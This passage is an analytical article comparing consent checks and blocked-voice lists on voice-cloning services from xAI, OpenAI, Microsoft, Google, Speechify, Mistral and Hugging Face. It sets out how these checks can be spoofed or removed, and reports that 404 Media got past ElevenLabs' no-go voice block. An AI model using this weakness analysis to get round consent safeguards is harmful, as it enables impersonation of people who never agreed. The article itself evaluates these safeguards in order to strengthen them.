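The voice comparison in xAI's console is ordinary practice. Its Enterprise create endpoint looks much weaker than competitors' services, because xAI documents neither a passphrase nor a voice comparison there. Such checks are practical through an API. OpenAI's customers can clone a recorded voice only through its API, and they have to send the consent recording that way too. xAI may have good reasons to exempt business customers, such as a hospital with an old recording of a patient, but OpenAI asks each speaker for a recording even though it limits access to selected customers.

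Speechify has also recently tightened its consent check. It was one of the four services that relied on the user's word when Consumer Reports tested them, and the August 2026 version of its API still accepted the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. Speechify now rejects such requests and requires the speaker to read a phrase it issues. According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the system checks the recording against both the phrase and the voice to be cloned, then keeps it as a record of consent. Speechify gave customers less than its usual twelve months to adapt because it considered cloning without such a check "a safety liability". The change did not affect voices that customers had already cloned, so any made without permission may still be in use.

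### Fixed statements of consent

A statement like OpenAI's expresses the speaker's agreement, which xAI's six unrelated nouns do not. An office manager would also struggle to pass such a statement off as a microphone test.

The drawback is that anyone can know the sentence in advance, because OpenAI publishes it in 16 languages and every speaker of a given language reads the same words. A recording of it therefore can't show that the speaker made it today or for this clone. OpenAI also lets a customer use one consent recording for several voices by the same actor. This saves the actor from rereading the sentence whenever a sample turns out badly, but a customer who has the consent recording and another sample of her speech could also make a second clone without asking her.

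Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* describes a separate cloning product, which was open only to invited customers in late 2025. Its English consent sentence is the same as OpenAI's except for the company's name, and customers may not substitute their own. The name ties the recording to one provider, but neither sentence names the customer who will control the clone. An actor at an advertising agency could truthfully say that she consented to OpenAI making a model of her voice while knowing little about what the agency planned to do with it.

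Microsoft handles this better because the spoken company name has to match the one the customer enters, so an advertising agency shouldn't be able to use a recording that an actor made for a bank. The speaker's name has to match too, which gives an investigator a lead, although someone could say a false name and type the same one into the form. Oddly, Microsoft's example has the speaker say "I am aware" rather than "I agree". Most people would understand this as permission, but an employee who objected to the plan could also read it aloud truthfully.

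Microsoft accepts a statement that the speaker recorded earlier or records live on its website. When the statement is predictable, a live recording is little better than an earlier one for checking that the speaker is present. Software can also produce any of these sentences in a synthetic voice, just as it can produce xAI's nouns, so all these services need spoofing detection too.

Any requirement to speak excludes some of the people who could benefit most from a voice clone. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Her doctors restored her voice using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. This was part of a small trial in which OpenAI's partners had to obtain the speaker's consent themselves. Under the current rules, she would have to read a 21-word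 sentence exactly, and her voice would have to match the one in the video.

### Hugging Face's freshly generated sentence

Hugging Face's proposal, which it calls a voice consent gate, combines a clear statement of consent with words that nobody could have known in advance. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes two sentences for the session. In the first, the speaker consents to the use of their voice with a named cloning model. The second is about a randomly chosen everyday topic, such as the weather or coffee.
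2. The speaker reads both sentences aloud.
3. Speech-to-text software transcribes the reading, and the program compares the transcript with the sentences.
4. If they match, the program unlocks the cloning model, which learns the voice from the same recording.

The second sentence makes the words hard to predict. It also improves the cloning, because the model needs audio with a variety of vowels and consonants, and the consent statement alone may not contain enough of them. Hugging Face recommends recording directly from a microphone and not allowing uploads, so that nobody can submit an edited version of an earlier recording.

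Hugging Face suggests a passage of about 20 words, which would give xAI's speaker match more speech to compare but make the transcript check harder to pass. If the software gets 97 per cent of words right, as in the earlier example, it will transcribe all 20 correctly only 54 per cent of the time. A program that required a perfect match would reject nearly half of its honest users. If it allowed up to two wrong words, it would reject about one in fifty.

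A program that only counted errors could accept a refusal, because "I do not give my consent" has just two more words than "I give my consent". It would be safer to require an exact match for the words that express consent and allow errors in the rest. xAI's six nouns avoid this problem because they don't form a statement that could be reversed.

Hugging Face acknowledges that its design is "not foolproof", since someone could produce the new sentences with another text-to-speech system. One commenter raised the same objection, and another pointed out that an explicit sentence of consent is at least harder to obtain under an innocent pretext than an ordinary voice sample. Hugging Face suggests that later versions could compare speaker embeddings or look for evidence that the audio was recorded live. It also describes a variant in which the speaker consents to having the voice built from other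 recordings. This closely resembles xAI's process and needs a speaker match for the same reason.

### Lists of blocked voices

A list of blocked voices works in the opposite way to a consent check. The service stores speaker embeddings of people likely to be impersonated, such as presidents and pop stars, and compares each new sample with all of them. If the sample is too similar to any of them, the service refuses to clone the voice, whatever the customer says about consent.

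In March 2024, OpenAI presented Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from 15 seconds of audio. The company argued that any broad release of this technology should come with a check that the speaker was "knowingly adding their voice to the service" and a "no-go voice list" to protect prominent figures. AIwire (2024) welcomed OpenAI's openness about the risk of misuse but expected the real challenges to emerge once the public could use the technology.

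For a while, OpenAI avoided those challenges by holding the product back. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) confirmed that Voice Engine was still not widely available and that GPT-4o, its new model with built-in speech, would speak only in preset voices. Since then, OpenAI has opened cloning to eligible customers and adopted a version of its first recommendation, the consent recording. Its current instructions for making a voice don't mention the list of blocked voices it once presented as a safeguard, though OpenAI may run such a list without telling customers.

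ElevenLabs introduced a list of "no-go voices" after somebody used its tools for a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden. The policy prohibited clones of politicians running for office. 404 Media then found a way around the block and cloned the voices of Biden and celebrities including Taylor Swift. An account cost $1 a month to start with, and a clone needed about a minute of audio.

The test shows that the original block was not reliable. It is weaker evidence about lists in general, because it covered one company's early version, which ElevenLabs has had more than two years to improve. Part of the difficulty is permanent, though, because the software has to recognise a voice in audio chosen by someone who wants to avoid recognition and can see whether each attempt succeeds.

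False matches limit how readily a service can block voices that resemble those on its protected list. Suppose the list has 1,000 people, and each comparison has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly matching an innocent customer. If the comparisons were independent, that customer would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of matching at least one person on the list. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the service would need a threshold that gave a false match in only about one comparison in 100,000. That stricter threshold would also miss more genuine recordings of the people on the list.

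Even an imperfect list could be useful to xAI, because it doesn't depend on the passphrase. If an impostor got past both current checks with a synthetic reading in a senator's voice, the reference recording would still sound like the senator, so the list could catch it. The list would also work on the Enterprise create endpoint, where the customer sends only one recording. Senators who wanted to clone their own voices would need an exception, presumably after staff confirmed the request was genuine.

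A list can't protect people who aren't on it, such as a daughter whose voice a scammer imitates to get money from her parents. No company would think to list her, and listing every private person would cause too many false alarms to manage. A check that the speaker is present and agrees is much more important for her.

### Where someone can go after a refusal

Whether xAI's checks matter depends partly on whether an impostor can clone a voice elsewhere. Someone with only an old recording is unlikely to succeed with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or now Speechify, which all require the speaker to read something. Other hosted services may ask for less. Mistral, a French AI company, instructs programmers to create a voice by sending a name and an audio sample. Its terms prohibit cloning anyone without explicit consent, so its documented safeguard resembles the one for xAI's Enterprise customers.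 Mistral may also screen customers or recordings in ways its instructions don't describe.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem for any company's checks. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run on their own computer. A developer can include a consent check in the accompanying program, but users can remove it. The developer also has no account to suspend if somebody misuses the model, and may never learn of the misuse.

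In Hugging Face's demonstration, the consent gate is a separate piece of code placed in front of the cloning model, and Hugging Face invites developers to take the code apart and adapt it. One reader reported doing so, generating the consent sentences on their own machine and cloning voices with a different model, XTTS v2. That adaptation was constructive, but someone else could remove the gate just as freely. A consent gate in open software can help honest developers check for consent, while a company that runs a hosted service can also enforce the gate against dishonest customers.

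The amount of audio needed is unlikely to be an obstacle. According to Hugging Face, by October 2025 some cloning systems could produce speech similar to a speaker's from a single sentence. Quality may be more of an obstacle. In the Czech forensic experiment, ElevenLabs' clones did better than those from an open-source system. But the experiment was tiny and the open-source system was already old, so the result can't show that hosted services still have an advantage.

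An impostor may also need to hold a live conversation, which xAI's speech-to-speech product lets a customer do in a cloned voice without running any models. Doing the same at home would require connecting a cloning model to software that understands the other person and answers without long pauses. A skilled programmer could do this, and an AI coding assistant would make it easier, but it is much more work than making a short fake voice message. xAI's checks are therefore likely to prevent more harm when the abuse depends on live calls, or on many calls at once, than when one short clip is enough.

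### What a check on one service can still achieve

The argument that impostors can use another service is strongest for determined ones, and many people who misuse a convenient tool are not determined. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 900 people want to clone someone's voice without permission as a joke or on impulse, and another 100 are planning a fraud. xAI's checks turn away 95 per cent of each group. Of those turned away, 30 per cent of the casual users and 95 per cent of the fraudsters make an equally good clone elsewhere.

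The checks then prevent about 599 casual clones but only about five fraudulent ones. They prevent most of the harassment and humiliation but almost none of the fraud, so people can reasonably disagree about how useful they are, depending on which harm concerns them most.

The sexual images made with Grok are some evidence that some people who misuse a convenient tool would not look for another. People could already make such images with other software, but users made millions of them once the tool was built into X, a social network they already used. The comparison with voices is loose, since Custom Voices is a product for developers and far fewer people encounter it by chance.

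The Biden robocall was a deliberate political deception, and whoever made the audio used a commercial service. This is evidence against assuming that anyone with bad intentions will run a model at home, though one case from 2024 can't show which tools most fraudsters use today.

A larger collection of solved cases could also be misleading. Investigators have a better chance of tracing a fake to a hosted service, which has accounts, payments and sometimes watermarks, than to a model on a private computer, which leaves much less evidence. If investigators identified the tool in 100 frauds and traced 80 to hosted services, the share among all frauds could be far below 80 per cent.

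The same difference is a reason to value checks on hosted services. Even if an impostor gets past them, the company may have evidence that an open-weight model would not have produced. Speechify keeps the consent recording. Google adds a watermark, SynthID, to every clip from its Gemini audio models, and Constantin reports that cloned voices also carry provenance metadata. Such records could help the police, and they could deter customers who don't want to give a recording and payment details to a company while breaking its rules.

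xAI's records could be less useful. When a customer deletes a voice, xAI's system also deletes the reference recording, and xAI hasn't said whether its generated speech carries a watermark. Without one, investigators might never learn that they should ask xAI for its records. Deletion also protects honest customers who don't want a company to keep their voices indefinitely, so xAI would have to weigh their privacy against the value of the evidence. It could keep the passphrase recording for a limited period after a deletion, which would preserve some evidence without storing the longer recording that is more useful for cloning.

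A check also protects xAI. It reduces the chance that the company's software will be behind the next well-known fake, and it gives xAI a better answer if a victim or a state attorney general asks what it did to prevent one. xAI gets this protection even if the impostor succeeds with another company's tool. But the benefit is mainly to xAI, and it shouldn't count as harm prevented if the victim gets the same phone call in a voice made elsewhere.

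The value of one company's check also depends on what other companies do. If Speechify still accepted a name and an email address, someone turned away by xAI could go there. Now that Speechify requires people to read text aloud, they have to find a less careful service or learn to run a model themselves, and some will give up. Each additional company that checks makes the existing checks more useful, so a company that drops its own because customers can go elsewhere weakens the others'.

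Companies' consent checks cannot remove the voice-cloning models that people have already downloaded. OpenAI took this into account in 2024, when it recommended that, whether or not it released Voice Engine widely, banks stop using voices to confirm customers' identities and the public be taught more about deceptive AI. Those measures work against a clone from any source. OpenAI also recommended consent checks, which make voices harder to copy and can be used alongside the other measures.
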